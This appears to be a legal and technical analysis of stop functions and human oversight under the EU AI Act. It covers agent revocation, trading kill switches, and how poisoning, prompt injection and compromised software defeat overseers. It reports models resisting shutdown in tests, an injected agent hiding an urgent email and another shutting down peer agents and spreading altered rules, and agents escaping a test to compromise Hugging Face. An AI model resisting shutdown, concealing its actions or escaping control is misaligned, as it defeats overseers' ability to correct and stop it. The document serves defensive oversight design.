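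Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water, during an AI-related interruption. Perez found no such duty in existing business continuity law or the AI rules. Article 15 of the AI Act provides only that robustness may be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup plans. A defined minimum is more realistic than a promise of normal service, because few organisations can afford to keep a full manual workforce in reserve.

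A deployer may also have to cope with a stop it did not order. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. A hospital whose triage tool ran on one of those models would have needed a fallback for more than two weeks. The ability to stop part of a service matters because a provider without it has to stop the whole service, as Anthropic did here.

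### Four kinds of interruption

Perez compares stops by asking what people can technically halt, who has the authority, what evidence justifies a halt, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ across four kinds of technology:

| | How it stops | Who may stop it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | At once, usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see |
| Process plant | In stages, because an abrupt halt is dangerous | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Instrument readings beyond set limits |
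| Railway | In coordination with other trains | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act on it | Signals defined in rule books |
| Agentic AI | In parts, some of which may keep running | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement |

Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When another rider became trapped in the same escalator in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents are not enough to prove that the campaign worked, but a deployer would be unwise to assume that people will use a stop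 button just because it is there.

In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. This gives a role to people who notice a danger but cannot judge how to shut down safely. A hospital could do the same with its triage tool, so that a receptionist who sees the ranking go wrong can alert the nurse in charge.

Railways show why a stop control needs to give feedback. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can choose a safe place to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track after seeing no response. An overseer who presses "stop" similarly needs to see whether the system received the command,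 what has halted and what is still running.

### How often anyone stops harmful AI

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez settled their disagreements, partly by personal review and partly by rules fixed in advance, and excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%, no stop occurred.

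Only 32 of the 241 stops worked like a stop button, with a technical cutoff acting in real time. In most of the others, a company withdrew its product, a regulator or court intervened, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez divided these into cases where the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or compel its use, and cases where someone would first have had to build the technology:

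| Stop possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems (also counted above) | 5 | 30 |

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. In cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, people usually lacked the means to stop the system rather than the authority.

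The 80% figure does not measure how often stop buttons fail, because the database contains only reported incidents and a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to be reported. Perez also counted an incident as "no stop" if the harm was over before anyone could intervene, as in a fatal car crash in 2016, even if the company or the authorities responded later.

The split between law and technology is less certain. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five, so the models could be wrong even when they agreed.

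A coding convention affects the result even more. Perez had the models classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, reasoning that victims mainly needed a duty to remove the material and a remedy that worked across borders. But reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible either. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were counted as missing technology instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80% to about 41%, and the main finding would no longer hold.

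That convention affects the reversed pattern less, because the pattern mostly concerns what machines did rather than what people posted, but the numbers are small. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. Of the 51 physical cases, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice. The data therefore support Article 14's requirement for a built-in stop in the case of machines that move, but provide little evidence about the office agents companies are now deploying.

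### Halting an agent spread over several services

The bank's loan agent might use a model run by one company, a program on another company's server, and the payment systems of two banks. Halting any one of these can leave the others running:

| Measure | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the model | New instructions | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New requests that use them | Work that other services have already accepted |
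| Block access to a tool | That route | Attempts through another tool |
| Shut down the program's server | The program on that server | Tasks queued elsewhere, or a copy started on another server |
| Cancel queued tasks | Work that has not begun | Work in progress |

Neither these measures nor cutting the electricity undoes a completed payment. Perez warns that cutting the electricity may also destroy the logs needed to establish what happened.

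Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use an account or service. Revoking them is a good first step because it does not require the agent's cooperation. The agent may have passed some of its access to sub-agents, which carry out parts of the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual and technical scheme in which revoking the original authority also invalidates every credential derived from it. Even then, a copied credential can still work at any service the revocation has not yet reached.

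*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why an agent can appear to have stopped when it has not. In the loan example, an officer might receive confirmation that the task has been cancelled, revoke the agent's credentials and see its program close. But if the payment system has already accepted an instruction to send €9,000 at six o'clock, the money will still leave. The officer's three observations are all correct, but even together they do not rule out further effects from the agent.

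In their solution, the bank first withdraws the agent's authority at the source, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service that could carry out an action then sets up a barrier against anything that relies on the old authority. Zhu and Wang tested this with actions scheduled before the stop. Two runs that only cancelled the task, and one that only withdrew the authority, let the late action through. Two runs that also used the barriers blocked it. These results support the design, but the tests did not involve real outside providers, so they don't show that today's services can implement it.

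The bank also has to account for messages in transit. One service can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while an instruction is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent against a record of its arrival. Their method gives one of three results: the authority has no remaining effect, it still has one, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service fails to reply, the evidence counts as insufficient. An overseer's screen should also distinguish "stopped" from "no answer", because they call for different responses.

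A stop can also be too broad. If the same payment service handles another department's transfers, shutting it down would interrupt work unrelated to the faulty agent. Zhu and Wang let such work continue if it has its own valid authority.

Overseers can restrict an agent without shutting it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to provide ways to slow, pause, isolate and finally terminate an agent, and advises deployers to decide which problems justify each step. Where complete termination would cause a significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing the agent's powers instead, on terms the parties agreed beforehand. For example, the bank could let its agent finish repaying the translator's old loan but not start a new application.

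The system also has to check who is ordering the stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. But strict identity checks can delay an emergency stop. A sensible compromise is to make pausing easy, for instance by letting any employee on duty do it, and to require stronger proof of identity for deleting data, transferring control or restarting. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez recommends a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

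Some AI models have resisted being shut down in tests, so a stop must rely on controls outside the model that it cannot change. This is feasible because a model cannot, for example, send a payment by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account carries it out. An overseer who can block that program or withdraw its access can stop the payment whatever the model outputs.

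### The kill functionality of trading firms

EU financial regulation already has a precise rule for halting automated trading systems, which can send orders to several exchanges faster than anyone can read them. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use these systems to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

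That second duty makes a selective stop possible. A firm that knows which orders came from a faulty algorithm can cancel those and leave the rest. A company that runs several AI agents would need similar labels on every queued task, recording which agent created it and on whose behalf.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the EU's securities markets authority, explains that a firm may meet the rule with a combination of procedures and switches suited to its systems, rather than a literal button, and may include gradual steps to avoid disrupting the market. However, a single decision by the firm must be enough to immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The regulation also calls for checks before an order goes out and real-time alerts for signs of disorderly trading, which give the firm evidence for that decision.

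Exchanges have a separate stop that works even if a trading firm's own controls fail. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which sets EU rules for trading venues, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in listed circumstances. These include a request from a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders, erroneous duplicates in the order book, and a suspension by the market operator or the authority.

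Trading systems are easier to bring to a safe state than most AI systems because each order is a distinct item and the exchange has a list of those still open. A credit score may already have influenced a decision in another department, and there may be no complete list of an agent's unfinished work. Even in trading, cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades, and it can leave a firm exposed if it has bought shares and cancels the sale that was meant to offset them.

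### Whether Article 14(4)(e) is too vague

Perez surveyed a broad but incomplete selection of 40 laws, standards and corporate policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement concerning a stop, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for halting an AI system in operation. None specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Perez criticises Article 14(4)(e) for requiring providers to build a stop but leaving open who may order it, what should trigger it and when operation may resume.

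The criticism about authority is only partly right. Article 14(4) gives overseers the ability to stop the system, and Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a risky system and to choose overseers with enough authority. Providers must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The Act is much weaker where several companies control parts of the same system. It requires them to notify one another but not to coordinate a halt, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling a system, but they have no power to use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

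Perez objects that deployers judge for themselves when the risk justifies stopping the system, and that they depend on instructions written by the provider. The objection is fair because both may lose money if the system stops. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch tied to particular events works only if someone can foresee and specify those events, which is often impossible for agents in unfamiliar situations. They present this as a weakness of kill switches. It is also an argument against writing a closed list of triggers into the law. Exchanges can work from a list because duplicated orders look much the same everywhere. For AI systems, a few fixed triggers combined with the overseer's freedom to stop the system on suspicion would probably work better than either alone.

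The AI Act's lack of a rule on restarting a stopped system is its hardest omission to defend. An overseer who halts the triage tool at night could find it running again in the morning because a manager wanted shorter queues. Aviation regulators handled this better after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, letting each aircraft fly again only after specified corrections. The Act could require someone to record why a restart is safe, without prescribing the technical test.

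The best argument for a flexible rule is that the safe state differs so much from one system to another. A rule that required cutting the power would work for a heater but would endanger a patient if applied to a system used in surgery. Nannini and colleagues explain that the legislature deliberately defined AI systems by what they do, so that it would not have to keep updating the law as designs changed. The legislature left the detail to technical standards, but the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

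The trading rules suggest that a law can require a specific result and leave the method open. Article 14(4)(e) specifies a result, a halt in a safe state, but gives no means of checking whether a particular system achieves it. A provider can make this checkable by documenting what halts in its system, where, on whose order, on what evidence and how fast, what takes over, and the conditions for restarting. These details could go in the instructions for use, which Article 13 already requires to describe the oversight measures. Article 26 would then oblige the deployer to follow them.

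## What a successful attack does to each part of oversight

The faults described so far have been accidents, such as a failed sensor, a typing error or a bad update. An attacker can cause the same faults deliberately, and can sometimes also control what the overseer sees and whether the stop works. The AI Act deals with attacks mainly in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

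### What Article 15(5) requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The paragraph lists poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

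A provider needs to respond to an attack, resolve it and control for it only if prevention can fail, so the paragraph was evidently written on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. But it does not mention people, so a provider could try to comply with software alone, such as a filter that rejects suspicious inputs and a program that restores an earlier version of the model.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that Article 15(4) covers unintentional causes of failure and Article 15(5) covers deliberate ones. They criticise this division because the EU's Cybersecurity Act treats both as cybersecurity. The division is also of little use to an overseer. A loan officer who finds an income of €4,200 instead of €42,000 cannot tell from the screen whether a colleague mistyped it or an intruder changed it.

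### Whether an attack is "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

Article 14(2) requires oversight to address the risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. A provider could argue that an attack is neither, and that its overseers therefore only need to handle honest mistakes.

The definition of misuse leaves room for disagreement. Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives it as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". An attacker's behaviour is human behaviour, and the provider of a recruitment agent can easily foresee that some applicants will try to manipulate it. The definition does not restrict misuse to the deployer's own staff. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*,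 argues that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse, and describes cybersecurity threats as "risk multipliers" for AI systems.

However, misuse is a kind of use, and someone who plants false records in the training data years before a bank buys the system has not used it. The Act deals with hostile third parties separately in Article 15(5), which suggests that the legislators did not regard them as misusers. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 supports this narrower reading, because its rule on control systems expressly includes reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, while Article 14(2) does not mention them.

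The narrower reading seems slightly better, at least for poisoned data, but the choice usually makes no difference. A loan officer using a poisoned scoring system is still using it for its intended purpose, and that use creates the risk to applicants. Article 14(2) also emphasises risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. An attack that has defeated the security measures is such a risk. The AI Office (2025), the part of the European Commission that helps to implement the Act, described it in a presentation as "a unified approach to safety and security".

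Whether an attack counts as misuse matters when the attacker uses a system for a purpose other than the intended one, such as making a recruitment agent send fraudulent job offers. If the attack isn't misuse, Article 14(2) does not cover it, and a provider could leave such cases out of the overseers' training and the tests of the stop function. Article 15(5) would still require a response, but not necessarily a human one. No court has decided the question, so a cautious provider would design for both possibilities.

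### Four kinds of attack

Four kinds of attack can change what a high-risk system does:

- **Poisoning.** The attacker alters the data a model learns from, or a ready-made component that the provider builds into the system. For example, a scoring model might learn to approve anyone who names a particular employer.
- **Crafted inputs.** The attacker leaves the model alone but gives it an input designed to cause an error, such as an altered medical scan.
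- **Prompt injection.** The attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a CV or an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.
- **Compromise of surrounding software.** The attacker gains control of something around the model, such as the database, the overseer's screen or the program that carries out commands.

Attacks that only steal information are outside this list because they need not change the system's behaviour. The four kinds affect oversight differently:

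| Attack | What the overseer sees | Does the output look plausible? | Does an override help? | Does the stop still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A system that works normally except in cases the attacker chose | Usually | In this case, but the next one will go wrong too | Yes, but a backup model may have learned from the same data |
| Crafted input | One result that may or may not look odd | It depends whether the attack also altered the overseer's evidence | Yes, if the overseer notices | Yes, though blocking the input may be enough |
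| Prompt injection | Finished work and the agent's own report on it | Usually | For the result, but not for emails or payments already sent | Only if it acts outside the agent |
| Compromised software | Possibly only what the intruder allows | Often, because the intruder can alter the display | Perhaps not, because the correction may never leave the screen | Perhaps not, if it relies on the same software |

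Poisoning and crafted inputs usually leave the overseer's controls intact but make it hard to know when to use them. Prompt injection also makes the agent's account of its work unreliable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed the compromise in its final answer. In one scenario, an agent asked to check for urgent emails marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so an overseer who reads only the summary would not know to intervene.

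Compromised software is the most dangerous of the four for oversight because it can disable several parts of it at once. Suppose an intruder controls the server between the water mains and the control room. The overseer sees normal pressure and has no reason to press "stop". If a resident phones to report a flooded street, the overseer presses the button and the screen shows "stopped", but the valves keep moving.

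### Whether people notice manipulated images

The earliest of these reader studies, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), shows how an attack can deceive the model and the overseer together. The study used AI to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from mammograms that showed cancer. A diagnostic model had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it changed its answer on the altered versions of 251 (69%). The model erred most often when signs of cancer were removed, missing 42 of 44 cases.

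Five breast-imaging specialists then examined 436 images, half of them altered, and identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best reader also recognised 94% of the real images. The least experienced reader caught 44% of the fakes and recognised 61% of the real images, which together is barely better than guessing.

The researchers then showed the readers 100 altered images beside the originals and tested them again. One reader improved from catching 35% of the fakes to 51%, with almost no loss on real images. Another improved from 51% to 65% but recognised only 49% of the real images, down from 65%. That reader had mostly become more suspicious, not better at telling real from fake. The least experienced reader got worse, catching only 27% of the fakes. A provider that relies on training people to detect attacks therefore needs to test the result, including the effect on genuine inputs.

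Zhou and colleagues point out that an attack which adds only invisible noise may be easier for an expert to catch, because the picture still shows a healthy breast and a diagnosis of cancer looks wrong. This qualifies a warning from Nolte and colleagues that human oversight often cannot detect adversarial changes to an input. The overseer may miss the change but still notice that the output does not fit the evidence, unless the attacker has altered the evidence too.

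Two studies from 2026 tested images made with general-purpose AI products, which anyone can use. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes an experiment with 17 radiologists. They first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing the study was about fakes. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew some images were fake, they classified 75% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those with more years of experience did no better.

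A hospital's overseers would normally be in the first situation, since nobody announces an attack. Giving the job to another AI would not obviously solve the problem, because the four AI models in the study correctly classified between 57% and 85% of the real and ChatGPT-made images. Even the model that made the fakes did not detect all of them.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to pick out synthetic chest X-rays. The radiologists identified 56% of those generated from a text description but only 34% of those generated by adding a disease to a real, healthy X-ray. They also wrongly rejected 8% of the real images. Four-fifths of the images were synthetic, far more than any hospital would expect, so the radiologists had much more reason to be suspicious than they would in practice.

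The radiologists then looked again at the fakes they had missed among those based on real X-rays. Each appeared beside a real image of the same disease, and they had to choose the synthetic one. They chose correctly in 79% to 84% of cases, depending on which AI had made the image. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time, so the improvement is real but smaller than it first appears. This result suggests that overseers benefit from having something trustworthy to compare with, although a hospital rarely has a matching image available.

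Wang and colleagues conclude that hospitals should verify where images come from rather than rely on visual inspection. For example, a scanner could digitally sign each image to make any later change detectable. This would protect the image on its way to the AI and the radiologist, but it would not help if the intruder controlled the scanner.

### Whether people notice a compromised agent

People who use a compromised AI agent seem to notice even less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate, but a hidden note in a CV had manipulated the agent's ranking. In another, they produced a medical report from a questionnaire that someone had tampered with.

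Everyone received one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted even "unsure" as noticing:

| Warning | Share who noticed |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25% |

The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain, but even with the strongest warning, three-quarters of participants noticed nothing. About 75% of participants had been confident that they could spot problems with AI. Those with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than the others.

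The alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share of people who noticed the attack from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 8% to 15% in a travel-booking task. Many people who missed the attack reported trusting the agent more after seeing the warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful product. A real system would also need software to detect suspicious outputs before it could interrupt anyone, and a good attack may defeat that software too.

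Checking more actively does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They tested and examined the work, but their checks did not produce the evidence needed to reveal a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find. The defects were not attacks, but an attacker who knows which checks an overseer usually runs can make sure the work passes them.

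An attacker can also learn how the overseer reacts. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes a hostile AI adviser that used data on human decisions to choose its advice and lowered team performance despite human oversight. The paper suggests the damage could be greater where people get no immediate feedback. Lending is one such setting, since a bank almost never learns which refusals were wrong.

Neither the X-ray studies nor Li and colleagues' experiment compares how often the same people miss attacks with how often they miss ordinary errors. A provider that needs this comparison will have to measure both rates for its own system.

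### Why safeguards fail together

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers and finds that they miss 40% of the scoring system's ordinary errors. Its security team estimates that one attack in ten gets past the technical defences. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 would then succeed, and the bank might expect its officers to miss 40 of them.

But the officers' 40% comes from ordinary errors. If they miss 85% of crafted ones, the same 100 successful attacks produce 85 misses, not 40. The correct calculation is:

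P(an attack succeeds and goes unnoticed) = P(it succeeds) × P(the overseer misses it, *given that it succeeds*)

The result is 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5%, more than double the 4% the bank expected. Multiplying the two original figures is valid only if a successful attack is no harder to notice than an ordinary error. An attack will often be harder to notice, because the attacker can discard versions that look suspicious and choose a moment when the overseer is busy.

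A second safeguard can make the mistake much larger. Suppose the bank adds an automatic alarm that misses 20% of ordinary errors. If the bank assumes that the alarm and the officers fail independently, it will expect 8 of the 100 attacks to get past both (100 × 0.4 × 0.2). But the alarm reads the same falsified data as the scoring system, so it stays silent in 90 of the 100. The officers have learned to trust a silent alarm, and they miss 81 of those 90.

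A cruder check may protect applicants better if it uses different evidence. Suppose the bank replaces the alarm with a clerk who phones the applicant's employer on a number from a public register. The clerk finds fewer ordinary errors than the alarm. But if the clerk catches 60% of attacks, whether or not the officer has noticed anything, 34 of the officer's 85 misses remain, far fewer than with the alarm.

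Dependence does not always favour the attacker. A clumsy attack, such as a loan application with an income of €9 billion, may be easier to notice than an ordinary error. The bank should therefore measure how often its officers miss realistic attacks, rather than assume that they miss them more or less often than ordinary errors.

AI agents can also share a less visible weakness. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, explains that an attacker needs to plant instructions in a shared web page or document only once. The instructions can then take effect each time an agent reads it, and may affect several agents. A company that uses a second agent to review the first may gain little protection if both read the same CV.

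A compromised agent can also spread the attack to other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a staged exercise in which an agent followed rules kept in a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider added instructions disguised as special holidays. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the group's chat server, sent unauthorised emails, and shared the altered rules with other agents. If one of those agents had been the fallback, the attack could have disabled it before anybody needed it.

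### Keeping the alarm, evidence, stop and fallback separate

The design rule that follows is that alarms, evidence, the stop and the fallback must not depend on the component that may be compromised. For the water mains, where an intruder might control the AI's server, the rule has these consequences:

| | Fails with the AI's server | Works without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The AI reports that the pressure is too high | A pressure switch on the pipe sounds a bell in the control room |
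| Evidence | The server sends readings to the overseer's screen | A gauge sends readings over its own line |
| Stop | The overseer sends a command to the server | A switch makes the valve controllers refuse the AI's commands |
| Fallback | The server supplies the last valve settings | Each controller holds fixed settings that the server cannot change |

The overseer needs all four together. An overseer with a separate stop but no separate evidence would not know when to press it, and one with the evidence but no stop could only watch the pipe burst.

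Components that look separate on a diagram may share a password, a network or an administrator. To check, the provider can assume that an intruder controls the AI's server and knows every password stored on it, then list which of the four would still work. It should repeat the exercise for the database and the overseer's computer.

Attackers may also target the overseer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the AI system, on the communication between system and overseer, and on the overseer directly. An attacker might send a false alarm to make the overseer halt a system that is working properly. If there is time, the overseer can check the alarm against a second gauge. Otherwise, a fallback that limits the harm from an unnecessary stop helps.

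The same principle applies to agents' permissions, which Nannini and colleagues would enforce outside the generative model. A hidden instruction might make the bank's loan agent ignore a payment limit in its own instructions, but not one that the payment program enforces.

### The attack on a plant's emergency shutdown

Attackers can target even a dedicated safety system. In a case discovered in 2017, intruders planted malicious software, later called Triton, in the controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. These controllers were not AI, but they had the same role as the automatic stop on the water mains.

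The controllers twice detected an internal inconsistency and shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. After the second shutdown, the plant brought in outside investigators, who found the intrusion. In December, the security firm FireEye published a description of the attackers' software so that others could look for it.

The controllers were separate devices, but the intruders could reach them through the plant's network. Each controller also had a physical key that could block changes to its program, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Turning the key would have been easy, and no remote intruder could have undone it. The plant was fortunate that the controllers responded to an inconsistency by shutting down, because controllers that kept running might have failed to act in a real emergency.

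### What separation costs

Suppose the water company has 40 valve sites and installs a separate gauge with its own line at each, for €2,500 per site. Installation costs €100,000 and maintenance costs €8,000 a year, so the total is €18,000 a year if the equipment lasts ten years. A burst pipe costs €100,000, so the gauges pay for themselves if they prevent about one burst every five and a half years. They also catch ordinary sensor faults, so the company doesn't have to justify them by attacks alone.

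False alarms could cost more than the equipment. If the two gauges at each site disagree by accident once every two years, the company will have 20 disagreements a year. Stopping the system each time, at €2,000 a stop, would cost €40,000 a year. The company could instead send an alert and stop the system only if the separate gauge shows dangerous pressure. It could also install a third gauge at each site and follow the majority. Or it could protect only the ten sites where a burst would do the most harm, which would cut the cost of the equipment to €4,500 a year.

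For the bank, the main drawback of separate evidence is the time it takes. If fetching a tax return directly from the tax office adds three minutes to each six-minute review, the bank's three reviewers can check 140 files a day instead of 210. The bank could reserve the extra check for large loans and a random sample. The random sample is essential because an attacker who learned the threshold for large loans would stay just below it.

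Some separation is impractical. A hospital cannot scan every patient twice on machines from different manufacturers, and a small deployer may depend on one cloud company for almost everything. In those cases, the provider should at least state in its instructions which attacks would compromise the overseer's evidence or disable the stop function, so the deployer can arrange a manual alternative or decide not to use the system.

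### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published in May, is prEN 18282, the draft European standard for Article 15(5). Its table of contents lists separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, crafted inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Another clause covers threats to generative AI, and the definitions include prompt injection. A provider would also have to test its system, using methods that include red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

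The draft acknowledges that no provider can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft defines a "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. This definition could well include a separate stop.

However, the draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI. It leaves out conventional IT security, including much of what protects the overseer's screen, the passwords and the network that carries the stop command. It also states that it does not replace the requirements on human oversight, but the draft standard on human oversight has no heading on attacks. A provider could follow both drafts and still have a stop button that fails when the AI's server does.

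The law itself is broader. Under Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take into account, as appropriate, the underlying IT infrastructure, which attackers may exploit. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so following prEN 18282 would not prove that the stop is secure. The simplest remedy would be a clause in the oversight standard requiring providers to identify which attacks could disable each oversight measure.

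The drafters may also have to update their work on agents. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late for the working drafts. The version published in May defines the main kinds of prompt injection, but a provider cannot determine from the definitions alone where to enforce an agent's permissions.

### Protection against corruption in machinery law

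The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, comes closer to the design rule. It is due to apply from January 2027 and covers products such as factory robots, to which Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, headed "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. They must also protect software and data critical to the machine's compliance against accidental and intentional corruption.

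This avoids the AI Act's difficulty with intention, because a person standing next to a robot faces the same danger whether a technician or an intruder changed its speed limit. Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer would struggle to meet that requirement if one compromised program could both speed up the robot and disable its emergency stop.

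Neither section requires a separate channel in every case, and neither helps an applicant whose bank uses a compromised scoring system. But section 1.1.9 requires the machine to collect evidence of interventions in its critical software, whether legitimate or not, which would be useful for any high-risk AI system. If a manufacturer stores this evidence only on the robot's own controller, an intruder could erase it, so a copy should go somewhere the controller can add records but not change them.

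## Containing an attack, undoing its effects and restarting

Stopping a system after an attack prevents further harm but does not help the people it has already harmed. The deployer still has to find them, correct the decisions made about them and inform the right authorities, without destroying the evidence of what happened. The deployer can do little of this unless both it and the provider prepared before the attack.

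A hypothetical lender decides 2,000 loan applications a day with a scoring system bought from a software vendor. An intruder at the vendor tampers with an update so that the system approves anyone who names a certain fictitious employer, and the intruder's accomplices name it when they apply. To keep the approval rate normal, the update also makes the system refuse an equal number of genuine applicants who were just above the cut-off. After 12 days, a loan officer tries to phone the employer and discovers that it does not exist. By then the attack has altered 720 (3%) of the 24,000 decisions made since the update, half of them wrong approvals and half wrong refusals.

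| Step | Who acts | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Any officer reports; the security team assesses | A number to call at any hour, without needing proof |
| Limit or stop | The overseer or the security team | Authority to stop without a manager's consent |
| Switch to the fallback | The lending department | An earlier version that the vendor's updates cannot reach |
| Preserve evidence | Security teams at the lender and the vendor | Protected storage and a list of what to copy |
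| Find affected decisions | The lender, with the vendor's help | Logs with the right fields |
| Correct them | Loan officers | A list of everyone who receives scores |
| Notify | The lender and the vendor; authorities follow up | Contacts, deadlines and draft reports |
| Repair | The vendor | A trusted copy of the model and its training data |
| Restart | Named managers at the lender | Written conditions for restarting |

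The steps overlap in practice. Reporting deadlines can start running as soon as the lender learns of the incident, so the lender cannot wait until the seventh step to look them up.

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Waiting for an explanation would add about 60 altered decisions a day. The lender may be tempted to wait because a fictitious employer could be a sign of ordinary fraud.

Defenders can contain an attack without understanding it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

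Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a system, even without proof, if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. One approval naming a fictitious employer might not meet that test, but several naming the same one probably would.

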